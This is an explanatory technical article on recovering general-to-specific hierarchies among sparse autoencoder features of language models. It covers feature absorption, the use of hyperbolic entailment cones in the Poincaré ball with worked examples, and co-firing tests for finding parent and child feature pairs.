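# Representing parent and child features of sparse autoencoders with entailment cones in the Poincaré ball

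## What sparse autoencoder features are and why their hierarchy is lost

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained to break the internal state of a language model into parts that a person can interpret. It produces a long list of features, each of which responds to something recognisable in the text, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, immunology or errors in computer code. Many features can be ordered from general to specific, such as animal, dog and poodle, but the list does not record that order. One proposal is to record it with entailment cones, which are regions of a curved space called the Poincaré ball.

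### Activations, directions and the autoencoder

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a vector for every token, called the token's activation, which typically has thousands of entries. According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions in activation space, so an activation is roughly a sum of the directions of the concepts present. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write this as $f(x) = Az(x)$, where the columns of $A$ are the concept directions and the entries of $z(x)$, nearly all of them zero, give how strongly each concept is present in the input $x$.

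There are many more concepts than dimensions, so the directions cannot all be perpendicular. According to the superposition hypothesis, models get round this by using directions that are almost perpendicular, of which a high-dimensional space holds a great many. An SAE tries to recover those directions from the activations alone. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model of the AI company Anthropic. Their encoder turns an activation $\mathbf{x}$ into a strength for each feature $i$:

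$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or on with some positive strength. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up one vector per active feature:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small on average:

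$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds an amount proportional to the strength of each active feature, with coefficient $\lambda$. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

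More recent SAEs keep the encoder and decoder but change the rule that keeps the strengths sparse. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses two common variants: JumpReLU, which zeroes any strength below a threshold learned for each feature, and TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest strengths. A TopK SAE needs no penalty term, but each active feature still takes one of the $k$ places that another feature could have used.

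### Parents, children and partial orders

A feature's direction has no label, so people learn what the feature means by looking at the text that activates it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that a concept is, for practical purposes, a set of examples. Hierarchy then means that one set contains another, as the set of passages about animals contains all the passages about dogs.

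*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) states the same idea as an implication, in which one feature is the parent of another if it fires every time the child fires. For example, "animal" is present whenever "dog" is, but "animal" may also appear without "dog", as in a text about horses. The relation is transitive, so if "poodle" implies "dog" and "dog" implies "animal", then "poodle" implies "animal". Two different concepts also never imply each other. These two properties make the relation a partial order. It is called partial because some pairs, such as "dog" and "horse", have no implication in either direction.

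A hierarchy is a tree if every item has at most one immediate parent, but a language-model feature can have several. For example, a feature for the word "poodle" implies both "dog" and "starts with P". These parents are unrelated, so a tree could keep only one of them. Keeping both requires a directed acyclic graph (DAG), in which links run from general to specific and no chain of links returns to its start.

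Defining parent and child features by implication is limited, because it only considers which features fire together. *Tree SAE* (2026) points out that a feature which fires very often will count as the parent of many others, whatever it means. Also, "dog" implies "animal" in meaning, but an SAE's "animal" feature is not guaranteed to fire whenever its "dog" feature does, and the training objective discourages it from doing so.

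### Feature splitting

The parent may be missing from the dictionary. When researchers train a larger SAE on the same activations, several narrower features often replace a broad one, which is called feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" feature in their 1-million-feature dictionary, two in the 4-million-feature dictionary and eleven in the largest. In the running example, a small dictionary might contain "animal", while a large one contains "dog", "horse" and so on, but no "animal". The narrow features tend not to overlap, because each overlap would activate an extra feature, which training penalizes. The parent and its children are then in separate dictionaries, with no link between them.

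Peng and colleagues give a reason to think that larger dictionaries can reverse this loss. They prove that, if their formal version of the linear representation hypothesis holds and the sparsity is suitably chosen, a large enough dictionary recovers parents and children together. They then trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two text-embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for search and comparison. On three hierarchies (word prefixes, geography and species), recovery at every level was best at one of the two largest sizes, and some parents that had faded at intermediate sizes returned at larger ones. The result is encouraging, but it comes from embedding models and may not carry over to the activations inside a model that generates text. Even when the dictionary contains a parent feature, that feature can fail to fire on examples of its children.

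### How the sparsity penalty silences the parent

That failure is feature absorption, and a small sum shows where it comes from. Let $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{d}$ be perpendicular directions of length 1, for "animal" and for whatever is peculiar to dogs. A token about a horse has the activation $\mathbf{a}$ (leaving out what is peculiar to horses), and a token about a dog has $\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{d}$. An SAE can represent both perfectly in two ways:

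| | No absorption | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder vector of "animal" | $\mathbf{a}$ | $\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{d}$ |
| Decoder direction of "dog" | $\mathbf{d}$ | $\mathbf{d} + \mathbf{a}$ |
| Strength of "animal" on a dog token | 1 | 0 |
| Strength of "dog" on a dog token | 1 | 1 |
| Reconstruction of a dog token | $\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{d}$ | $\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{d}$ |
| Sum of strengths on a dog token | 2 | 1 |

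In the right-hand column, the "dog" feature includes the animal direction, so the "animal" feature adds nothing on dogs and stays off. It still fires on horses as before. Someone browsing its examples would see many kinds of animals and might never notice that dogs are missing.

Chanin and colleagues prove the general case with a dial $\delta$ that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The reconstruction is perfect at every setting, while the expected sparsity cost is

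$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

where $p_{11}$ is the probability that parent and child occur together and $p_{10}$ the probability that the parent occurs alone. Suppose that 5% of tokens concern dogs and another 20% concern other animals. The cost is then 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with it. This proof charges only for the strengths. Templeton and colleagues' penalty also counts the length of the decoder direction, which for $\mathbf{d} + \mathbf{a}$ is $\sqrt{2}$, and under that rule the absorbed cost comes to about 0.27. The saving shrinks by some 40% but does not go away.

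The proof compares settings within one family of weights, so it does not show whether training reaches the absorbed one. Chanin and colleagues tested this in a toy experiment with the same firing rates. They built activations from four perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions, one for each concept, and trained an SAE with four features on them. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one concept (the child) occurred only alongside another (the parent), the parent feature stopped firing when the child was present, and the child feature's decoder direction became the sum of the two concepts' directions.

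The effect weakened but persisted under less artificial conditions. When the strength of the parent concept varied somewhat, the parent feature fired at 0.22 instead of 1 if the child was present, and stopped firing when that strength dropped to 0.75. A weaker form of the pattern remained even when the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time. The blog post *Sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption*, which gives the same proof using "elephant" and "animal", argues that any SAE design that encourages sparsity should be prone to absorption.

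Chanin and colleagues found a case much like the toy example in an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. One feature fires on tokens starting with S but not on "short", and another fires on "short" and its variants. The "short" feature's decoder direction has only about a fifth of the first feature's similarity to the "starts with S" direction (as estimated by a separate classifier), but the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along that direction. Once they removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" feature, switching the feature off no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

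The literature also uses the word for nearly the opposite outcome. In Zhang, Yuan and colleagues' *HiPACE* (2026), "absorption" means that the children disappear into the parent. Their model has $k$ children active at once, each made of a shared parent direction plus a private part of length $\alpha$. Representing the children one by one costs $\lambda k$ and leaves no error; using the parent alone costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent alone is therefore cheaper when

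$$\lambda \geq \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

This never happens with a single active child, and as $k$ grows, the threshold falls from $2\alpha^2$ towards $\alpha^2$. A passage that mentions several breeds together could lose the breed features and keep the "dog" feature.

Absorption, as Chanin and colleagues define it, is the more troublesome of the two for reconstructing a hierarchy. The natural test for a parent feature is whether it fires whenever the child does, and absorption makes true parents fail that test.

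### Why a list of directions does not record the order

If the firing pattern is unreliable, the decoder directions might still hold the answer. They do contain a good deal of structure. Templeton and colleagues compared them by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio were close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature, and those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away. But swapping $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ leaves the formula unchanged, so "dog" is exactly as close to "animal" as "animal" is to "dog", and no cut-off on the cosine can determine which is more general.

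Nor does a high cosine show that two features are parent and child at all. Extend the absorption example by giving "poodle" the decoder direction $\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{d} + \mathbf{p}$ and "beagle" the direction $\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{d} + \mathbf{b}$, with all the component directions perpendicular and of length 1. The cosines follow by arithmetic:

| Pair | Is one a kind of the other? | Cosine |
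|---|---|---|
| dog, poodle | yes | 0.82 |
| animal, dog | yes | 0.71 |
| poodle, beagle | no | 0.67 |
| animal, poodle | yes | 0.58 |

The two breed features are closer to each other than the poodle feature is to the animal feature. Without absorption, the decoder directions would be $\mathbf{a}$, $\mathbf{d}$, $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{b}$, and every cosine in the table would be zero. Real features are messier than either case, and the symmetry of the formula affects them all.

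Training gives the length of the decoder vector no role in representing generality, such as shorter vectors for broader concepts. Doubling $\mathbf{d}_i$ and halving the strength $f_i$ changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty, which is why Templeton and colleagues multiply the strength by the length and treat the feature as only a direction.

A plain list probably leaves out more than hierarchy. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that the positions of feature vectors carry information that no list of descriptions conveys. One example is the days of the week, which lie in order around a circle. The post treats feature splitting as some evidence of a hierarchy and discusses Anthropic's idea of a tree that links features across dictionaries of different sizes, but doubts that a tree could account for the circles. *Incorporating Hierarchical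 Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) describes a basic limitation of the method, which "neither exploits nor represents the semantic relationships" between concepts. In response, that paper and *From Atoms to Trees* (2026) both build parents and children into the SAE itself.

Entailment cones add a directional test, since the point for "dog" can lie inside the cone of "animal" while the point for "animal" lies outside the cone of "dog". *Hyperbolic Entailment Cones for Learning Hierarchical Embeddings* (2018) shows that such cones define a partial order and can embed DAGs. That work tested them on "is a kind of" links between words. As of October 2026, no published SAE trained on language-model activations appears to use them.

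## How entailment cones in the Poincaré ball encode "is a kind of"

An entailment cone is a region that opens outward from a point. The point represents a concept, and every point inside the region represents a special case of it. A large hierarchy needs a lot of room inside each cone, because the cone for "animal" has to contain every kind of animal while the cones for "dog" and "horse" stay apart. Hyperbolic space has that room because its volume grows far faster with distance than the volume of flat space.

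### Distance in the Poincaré ball

The Poincaré ball is a map of hyperbolic space that fits inside an ordinary ball of radius 1. Like a flat map of the Earth, it distorts lengths. To find the hyperbolic length of a very short step at the point $x$, multiply its length on the map by

$$\lambda_x = \frac{2}{1 - \|x\|^2}$$

where $\|x\|$ is the norm of $x$, its ordinary distance from the centre. The factor is 2 at the centre, about 10.5 at norm 0.9 and about 100 at norm 0.99. It is the same in all directions at a given point, so the map preserves angles, and every angle in this section is one that a protractor would show.

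Adding up the steps along the shortest path between two points gives their distance:

$$d(x, y) = \mathrm{arcosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\|x - y\|^2}{(1 - \|x\|^2)(1 - \|y\|^2)}\right)$$

If one of the points is the centre, the formula simplifies to

$$d(0, x) = 2\,\mathrm{artanh}\,\|x\| = \ln\frac{1 + \|x\|}{1 - \|x\|}$$

Points at norms 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99 are therefore at distances 0.62, 1.39, 2.94 and 5.29 from the centre. The edge is infinitely far away and is not part of the space.

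The shortest paths, called geodesics, appear on the map as either straight lines through the centre or arcs of circles that meet the edge at right angles. The arcs bend towards the centre because a step of the same length on the map covers less hyperbolic distance there. Two points at norm 0.9 in perpendicular directions are 5.20 apart, and the detour through the centre is only slightly longer, at 5.89. Similarly, in a tree, the path between two leaves on different branches goes through a common ancestor.

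### Why exponential growth suits trees

*Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations* (Nickel and Kiela, 2017) compares the growth of a tree with the growth of the space around its root. Suppose the root of a tree has $b+1$ children and every other node has $b$. Level $\ell$ then contains $(b+1)b^{\ell-1}$ nodes, so each level is $b$ times as large as the one before. In the flat plane, a circle of radius $r$ has circumference $2\pi r$, which grows only linearly. In the hyperbolic plane, its circumference is $2\pi\sinh r$ and its area is $2\pi(\cosh r - 1)$, and both grow exponentially, as the tree does.

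Suppose that $b = 2$ and that each level lies one unit further out than the last. The room for each item is then:

| | Level 1 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Items on the level | 3 | 1,536 |
| Circumference per item, flat plane | 2.09 | 0.04 |
| Circumference per item, hyperbolic plane | 2.46 | 45 |

Trees that branch more widely need more space between levels, but a spacing of $\ln b$ is enough to keep up.

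This also explains why general concepts belong near the centre. A root should be fairly close to everything below it, and the centre is the point with the smallest distances to the rest of the ball. Specific concepts on different branches should be far from each other, and two points near the edge are far apart unless they lie in almost the same direction. In *Inferring Concept Hierarchies from Text Corpora via Hyperbolic Embeddings*, Le, Roller and colleagues (2019) therefore measure similarity by the distance between two points and generality by the norm. The geometry makes this arrangement convenient, but training still has to produce it.

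### Order embeddings and Poincaré embeddings

Entailment cones combine two earlier methods. The first comes from *Order-Embeddings of Images and Language* (Vendrov, Kiros and colleagues, 2015), which represents each concept by a list of non-negative numbers. One concept is a special case of another if each of its numbers is at least as large as the other's corresponding number. If "animal" is (1, 1) and "dog" is (3, 1), then "dog" is a special case of "animal", but not the reverse. The relation is automatically transitive, and the origin is the most general concept.

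Vendrov and colleagues tested this on WordNet, a hand-built database of English words with "is a kind of" links. Their model classified withheld links with 90.6% accuracy. The same model with cosine similarity in place of the ordering reached 84.2%, below the 88.2% from chaining together the known links. Direction mattered even more when they matched captions to images, treating a caption as more general than its image. The model ranked the right caption first for 46.7% of images, but for only 11.2% when they trained it with the order reversed.

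The weakness of order embeddings is that their regions always overlap. If "horse" is (1, 3), then the point (3, 3) is a special case of both "dog" and "horse", and a similar point exists for any pair of concepts. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Shadow Cones* that the method cannot represent categories with nothing in common, such as "canine" and "feline". Adding dimensions helps only slowly, because in $n$ dimensions at most $n$ regions can each have an unlimited volume that no other region overlaps.

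Nickel and Kiela's Poincaré embeddings fit a large hierarchy into a few dimensions. They trained points in the ball so that linked WordNet nouns ended up close together. When they reconstructed the links from the distances, the average rank of a true link was 4.9 in a 5-dimensional ball, compared with 1,157 in a 200-dimensional flat space.

But hyperbolic distance is symmetric, like cosine similarity, so swapping the two words in any training pair would leave the embedding unchanged. Nickel and Kiela used a score that combines the distance with the difference in norms to decide which word is more general. That score does not define a partial order, because "near" is not transitive. For example, "poodle" can be near "dog" and "dog" near "animal" while "poodle" is too far from "animal" to count as one.

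### The four properties of a cone

Ganea, Bécigneul and Hofmann's *Hyperbolic Entailment Cones for Learning Hierarchical Embeddings* keeps the ordering by regions and moves it into hyperbolic space. To build the cone of a point $x$, take the axis that runs from $x$ straight outward, away from the centre. Then follow every geodesic that leaves $x$ at an angle of at most $\psi(x)$ to that axis. The angle $\psi(x)$ is the half-aperture, and it remains to choose how wide it should be at each point. Ganea and colleagues require four properties:

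- Axial symmetry: the cone is equally wide on all sides of its axis, so one angle describes it.
- Rotation invariance: the half-aperture depends only on the norm of $x$ and not on its direction.
- Continuity: the half-aperture has no jumps as the norm changes.
- Transitivity: if $x'$ lies in the cone of $x$, then the whole cone of $x'$ lies in the cone of $x$.

The fourth property makes "lies in the cone of" behave like "is a kind of". Suzuki, Takahama and Onoda (2019) explain in *Hyperbolic Disk Embeddings for Directed Acyclic Graphs* that any partial order is equivalent to a nesting of sets, in which one item is below another exactly when everything below the first is also below the second. It is hard to find shapes that nest correctly and still leave enough room.

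Transitivity limits the half-aperture to 90°. If $x'$ lies on a side of the cone with apex $x$, the outward axis at $x'$ makes two angles with that side, one with each direction along it, and these add up to 180°. The cone at $x'$ must not cross the side, so its half-aperture cannot exceed the smaller angle, which is at most 90°. As $x'$ approaches $x$ along the side, the same limit holds at $x$ by continuity.

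A child is therefore always further from the centre than its parent, so two different points can never lie in each other's cones. A partial order requires this property.

### Deriving the half-aperture

A parent at $x$, a point $x'$ on the side of its cone and the centre $O$ form a triangle.

1. The side leaves $x$ at an angle $\psi(x)$ to the outward axis, so the triangle's angle at $x$ is $180° - \psi(x)$. The sine of this angle is $\sin\psi(x)$.
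2. Call the triangle's angle at $x'$ $\beta$. This is also the angle between the outward axis at $x'$ and the continuation of the side. The cone of $x'$ has to stay within the side, so $\psi(x') \leq \beta$.
3. The hyperbolic law of sines resembles the ordinary one, with the sinh of each length in place of the length. It gives $\sin\beta\,\sinh d(O, x') = \sin\psi(x)\,\sinh d(O, x)$.

Since $\beta$ is at most 90°, where the sine is increasing, these combine into

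$$\sin\psi(x')\,\sinh d(O, x') \;\leq\; \sin\psi(x)\,\sinh d(O, x)$$

The side of the cone runs all the way to the edge, so $x'$ can have any norm greater than that of $x$. The product of $\sin\psi$ and $\sinh d$ therefore must not increase with distance from the centre. As $\sinh d$ does increase, cones have to narrow outward. Cones that narrowed faster than necessary would still nest but would waste room, so Ganea and colleagues choose the widest ones allowed and keep the product constant. Write the constant as $2K$. The formula for the distance from the centre gives $\sinh d(O, x) = 2\|x\|/(1 - \|x\|^2)$, and therefore

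$$\psi(x) = \arcsin\left(K\,\frac{1 - \|x\|^2}{\|x\|}\right)$$

With this choice, $\psi(x')$ equals $\beta$, so when a child lies on the side of its parent's cone, the two cones share that side from the child to the edge of the ball.

The derivation shows that cones cannot be wider than this, and Ganea and colleagues prove that cones of this width satisfy transitivity. Yu and colleagues give a short proof of the same fact by picturing a glowing ball around the centre, with a hyperbolic radius $r$ such that $\sinh r = 2K$. The sides of every cone, extended backwards, are tangent to this ball. A point $y$ therefore lies in the cone of $x$ exactly when the geodesic from $y$ through $x$ goes on to hit the ball, which means that $x$ blocks part of the light reaching $y$.

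Now suppose that $y$ lies in the cone of $x$ and $z$ lies in the cone of $y$. The geodesic from $y$ through $x$ hits the ball at some point $a$, and the one from $z$ through $y$ hits it at some point $b$. The geodesic from $z$ through $x$ enters the triangle $aby$ at $x$ and must leave it. It cannot leave through the side $yb$, because it already meets that line at $z$ and two geodesics cross at most once. So it leaves through $ab$, which lies inside the ball because the ball is convex. Therefore $x$ also blocks part of the light reaching $z$, and $z$ lies in the cone of $x$.

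### Why there are no cones near the centre

The formula fails close to the centre, where the expression inside the arcsine exceeds 1. Cones exist only for

$$\|x\| \geq \frac{2K}{1 + \sqrt{1 + 4K^2}}$$

which is about 0.099 for $K = 0.1$. In Yu and colleagues' picture, the excluded region is the glowing ball itself, since a point inside a light source casts no shadow.

A different formula would not remove the gap. The concept at the centre should be the most general one, so its cone should fill the whole ball. For cones to widen smoothly to that size as their points approach the centre, their half-apertures would have to exceed 90°, which transitivity does not allow.

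No single concept can therefore contain all the others. Ganea and colleagues dropped the root of WordNet from their experiments on the grounds that it carries little information. A dictionary of sparse autoencoder features has no obvious root, so the lack of an all-containing concept may matter little there. The hole at the centre is more of a problem in training, because points usually start near the centre. Yu and colleagues and *Coneheads* (2023) both report that keeping points out of the hole makes good positions harder to find.

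A larger constant $K$ widens every cone but also enlarges the hole. Ganea and colleagues excluded a ball of radius 0.1, which allows values of $K$ up to about 0.101.

### Testing whether a point lies in a cone

To test whether $y$ is a special case of $x$, compute the exterior angle $\Xi(x, y)$, which is the angle at $x$ between the outward axis and the geodesic to $y$. Ganea and colleagues derive a closed form from the hyperbolic law of cosines:

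$$\cos\Xi(x, y) = \frac{(1 + s^2)\,p - (1 + t^2)\,s^2}{s\,\|x - y\|\,\sqrt{1 - 2p + s^2t^2}}$$

Here $s$ and $t$ are the norms of $x$ and $y$, and $p$ is their ordinary dot product. The point $y$ lies in the cone of $x$ when $\Xi(x, y) \leq \psi(x)$. In training, the penalty for a child outside its parent's cone is the amount by which $\Xi$ exceeds $\psi$.

Computers handle these formulas badly near the edge, where many norms are almost exactly 1. The largest single-precision norm below 1 corresponds to a hyperbolic distance of only about 17 from the centre. The survey *Hyperbolic Large Language Models* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists overflow and invalid values among the resulting problems.

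Le and colleagues therefore trained their cones in the Lorentz model, which describes the same space with different coordinates. A point $x$ of the ball becomes

$$\left(\frac{1 + \|x\|^2}{1 - \|x\|^2},\; \frac{2x}{1 - \|x\|^2}\right)$$

The cones do not change. The second part has length $\sinh d(O, x)$, so the half-aperture is $\arcsin(2K / \sinh d(O, x))$.

### A worked example

Take the plane with $K = 0.1$, and place "animal" at norm 0.3, "dog" at norm 0.6 and "poodle" at norm 0.9. These positions are only illustrative. The half-apertures follow from the norms alone:

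| Feature | Norm | Distance from centre | $K(1-\|x\|^2)/\|x\|$ | Half-aperture $\psi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.303 | 17.7° |
| dog | 0.6 | 1.39 | 0.107 | 6.1° |
| poodle | 0.9 | 2.94 | 0.021 | 1.2° |

Now suppose "animal" lies in the direction 0° and "dog" in the direction 5°, as seen from the centre. The dot product is $0.3 \times 0.6 \times \cos 5° \approx 0.1793$. In the formula for $\Xi$, the numerator is about 0.07305 and the denominator is about 0.07444, so their ratio is about 0.981 and $\Xi$ is about 11.1°. This is less than 17.7°, so "dog" lies in the cone of "animal".

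We can try the test on three more features: "poodle" at 6°, "horse" at norm 0.6 and −5°, and "pine" at norm 0.6 and 10°.

| Possible parent | Possible child | $\Xi$ | $\psi$ of the parent | In the cone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | dog | 11.1° | 17.7° | yes |
| dog | poodle | 4.2° | 6.1° | yes |
| animal | poodle | 11.2° | 17.7° | yes |
| dog | animal | 176.1° | 6.1° | no |
| dog | horse | 100.5° | 6.1° | no |
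| animal | pine | 21.9° | 17.7° | no |

The third row follows from the first two by transitivity. The fourth row reverses the first pair, and the test distinguishes parent from child, which a cosine could not do. "Dog" and "horse" have the same norm, so neither can lie in the other's cone, and the test correctly leaves them unordered. "Pine" has the same norm as "dog" but lies further to the side, just outside the cone of "animal", which extends to about 8.0° from its axis at norm 0.6.

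The directions in this example are coordinates in the ball, not the decoder directions of a sparse autoencoder. In the absorption example of the previous section, "animal" and "dog" had a cosine of 0.71, or an angle of 45°. A point 45° off the axis would be far outside the cone of "animal".

### How many children fit in a cone

The capacity of a cone depends on its shadow, which is the range of directions that it covers at the edge of the ball, seen from the centre. Letting $\|y\|$ approach 1 in the formula for $\Xi$, and setting $\Xi$ equal to $\psi$, gives the angle $\theta$ that the shadow reaches on each side of the axis:

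$$\tan\frac{\theta}{2} = \frac{1 - \|x\|}{1 + \|x\|}\,\tan\frac{\psi(x)}{2}$$

The shadow's half-width is about 9.6° for "animal" and 1.5° for "dog". These angles are smaller than the cones' half-apertures because the sides of each cone bend towards its axis on the map. Two cones are disjoint if their shadows don't overlap. The full shadow is 19.1° wide for "animal" and 3.1° for "dog", so six disjoint cones the size of "dog" fit inside the "animal" cone. About two dozen disjoint cones the size of "poodle" fit inside the "dog" cone.

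The figure of six applies to the plane. In three dimensions the shadows are round patches on a sphere, and the "animal" patch has almost 39 times the area of the "dog" patch. Round patches leave gaps between them, so somewhat fewer than 39 disjoint cones fit, but still several times more than six.

Ganea and colleagues also derive cones for flat space, where $\|x\|\sin\psi(x)$ stays constant and the shadow reaches as far as the half-aperture. Fitting six disjoint children inside each parent in the plane requires each level to be about six times as far from the centre as the level above, so five levels multiply the distance by $6^5 = 7{,}776$. In hyperbolic space the shadow shrinks roughly as $e^{-2d}$, so each new level only has to lie about $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 6 \approx 0.9$ further out, and five levels add about 4.5.

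The advantage is much smaller in higher dimensions. With flat cones in $n$ dimensions, the distance grows by a factor of only about $6^{1/(n-1)}$ per level. In ten dimensions this factor is roughly 1.2, so the distance grows less than threefold over five levels. The growth is still exponential in the depth of the tree. The extra room in hyperbolic space therefore helps most with deep hierarchies in few dimensions.

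### Features with several parents

Cones can overlap, so a feature can have parents that are unrelated to each other. If we add the feature "starts with P" to the example, at norm 0.3 and 14°, its half-aperture is 17.7°, like that of "animal". "Poodle" and "pine" lie inside its cone, at exterior angles of 14.9° and 8.9°, and "dog" lies outside, at 19.7°. "Poodle" is now in the cones of "dog", "animal" and "starts with P", and neither "animal" nor "starts with P" is in the other's cone.

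Cones do not record which parents are immediate. The points would be the same if the original graph linked "animal" to "poodle" directly as well as through "dog". Suzuki and colleagues note that this is true of every method based on a partial order. The smallest set of links is easy to recover by deleting each link that a chain of others already implies.

Suzuki and colleagues also argue that cones suit data in which the number of descendants grows exponentially, but not data in which the number of ancestors does too. The geometry supports this, since the possible ancestors of a point lie between it and the hole, in the region bounded by the two geodesics from the point that touch the hole. In the plane with $K = 0.1$, the area of this region stays below 0.35 however far out the point lies, whereas the area of the point's own cone is infinite. Many ancestors can fit in this region, but their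 cones then overlap heavily, which makes it hard to place a feature under some of them and not others. A feature such as "poodle" could have parents for its meaning, spelling, language and part of speech, so the objection may well apply to sparse autoencoders. More dimensions give the ancestors more directions to spread out in, but no one appears to have measured how many dimensions a dictionary of language-model features would need.

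## Finding parent and child pairs in a trained dictionary

Training cones requires a list of parent and child pairs, which an ordinary sparse autoencoder does not supply. Someone has to extract the pairs from the trained dictionary or take them from an outside source. Because cone containment is transitive, one wrong pair can imply others. If the list wrongly puts "dog" under "plant", then "poodle" and every other breed must also lie in the "plant" cone. A missing pair is harmless only when a chain of other pairs implies it.

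### Counting how often features fire together

The most common method starts from the definition of a parent as a feature that fires whenever the child does. Run a large amount of text through the model and the SAE, and count the tokens on which each feature is on. *Tree SAE* calls the resulting score activation coverage and accepts $p$ as a parent of $c$ if

$$\frac{\text{tokens with both } p \text{ and } c \text{ on}}{\text{tokens with } c \text{ on}} > \tau$$

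where $\tau$ is a chosen threshold. The fraction estimates the conditional probability that the parent is on, given that the child is. Here are some invented counts for 100,000 tokens:

| | "animal" on | "animal" off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" on | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |
| "dog" off | 5,040 | 93,960 | 99,000 |
| Total | 6,000 | 94,000 | 100,000 |

"Animal" is on for 960 of the 1,000 "dog" tokens, a coverage of 0.96, while "dog" is on for 960 of the 6,000 "animal" tokens, a coverage of 0.16. With $\tau = 0.95$, only the first coverage is high enough, so "animal" counts as a parent of "dog" and the edge runs from "animal" to "dog".

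The two fractions have the same numerator, so comparing them only shows which feature is more frequent, and that feature always comes out as the likelier parent. A pair suggests a hierarchy when one fraction is close to 1 and the other is much lower. If both are close to 1, the features are near-duplicates, and if both are middling, the features merely overlap.

Coverage estimates are unreliable for features that fire only a few times. If a child fires ten times and the parent is on each time, the measured coverage is 1, but the true value could be as low as 0.74 (at 95% confidence). Supporting a coverage of at least 0.95 requires 59 firings without an exception, and more in practice, because tokens from the same passage are not independent.

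Coverage with a threshold below 1 is also not transitive. Suppose "poodle" fires on exactly the 40 tokens in the table where "dog" is on and "animal" is off. Then "dog" covers all of "poodle" and "animal" covers 96% of "dog", but "animal" never fires with "poodle". Cones cannot reproduce this pattern, since they would place "poodle" inside "animal", which fits the meanings of the features even though the counts do not.

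### Parents that cover too much

A feature that fires on 97% of all tokens, regardless of their content, will have a coverage of about 0.97 for "dog", higher than the 0.96 for "animal". Dividing coverage by the parent's overall firing rate corrects for this. The ratio is 0.97/0.97 = 1 for this feature, the value expected by chance, and 0.96/0.06 = 16 for "animal".

This correction misses some cases. *Tree SAE* describes a feature that fires on 20% of tokens and has no apparent meaning, yet has perfect coverage of most of the rarer, interpretable features. Its ratio is 1/0.2 = 5, well above chance. A meaningful parent that fires on 20% of tokens could not score higher than 5 either, so the ratio does not distinguish them. The meaningless feature's decoder direction is close to the first principal component of the activations, the direction in which they vary most.

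In the paper's main counterexample, the parent has a clear meaning. It is a feature in an SAE for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and fires mostly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". It has three children according to the coverage measure. Two are more specialised time features, one of which represents "Monday", but the third fires on "Republican" and "Democrat". This political feature counts as a child because the time feature is on whenever it is, though only weakly, and coverage includes any strength above zero. That SAE has the paper's own tree design, but a similar false pair, with a coverage of 0.98, turned up in an SAE of a different design.

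Absorption can also leave a true parent firing weakly, as in the toy experiment by Chanin and colleagues, so a cut-off that ignores weak firings to remove the political feature could remove many true children as well. *Tree SAE* compared four ways of scoring joint firing, and the plain on-or-off count found the most pairs that passed the paper's stricter test of hierarchy. The worst of the four used firing strengths scaled by each feature's maximum.

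### The reconstruction condition

The stricter test adds a requirement about directions. Let $\mathbf{d}_p$ and $\mathbf{d}_c$ be the decoder directions of the parent and the child, and let $\mathbf{d}_c^*$ be the direction of the child's concept in activation space, all of length 1. The reconstruction score is

$$S(p, c) = \min\left(\mathbf{d}_c^* \cdot \mathbf{d}_c,\; \mathbf{d}_c^* \cdot \mathbf{d}_p\right)$$

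The score is high only if both features help to rebuild the child's concept. *Tree SAE* estimates the concept direction $\mathbf{d}_c^*$ by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish the tokens on which the child fires from all other tokens, and then taking the probe's weight vector. For its large-scale comparison, the paper uses a ranking instead of a fixed threshold and requires both features' decoder directions to be among the five in the dictionary that align best with the probe.

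The time feature aligns well with the probes for its two real children and poorly with the probe for the political feature. The meaningless feature with perfect coverage aligns very poorly with the probes for the ten features it covers best, ranking only within the top 20,000 of about 24,600 features.

Alignment is not enough without coverage. Another feature in the same SAE represents numerical prefixes and fires on "Mon" and "Poly". It aligns with the "Monday" probe slightly better than the time feature does, presumably because "Monday" starts with "Mon", so it would be the better parent if alignment were the only criterion.

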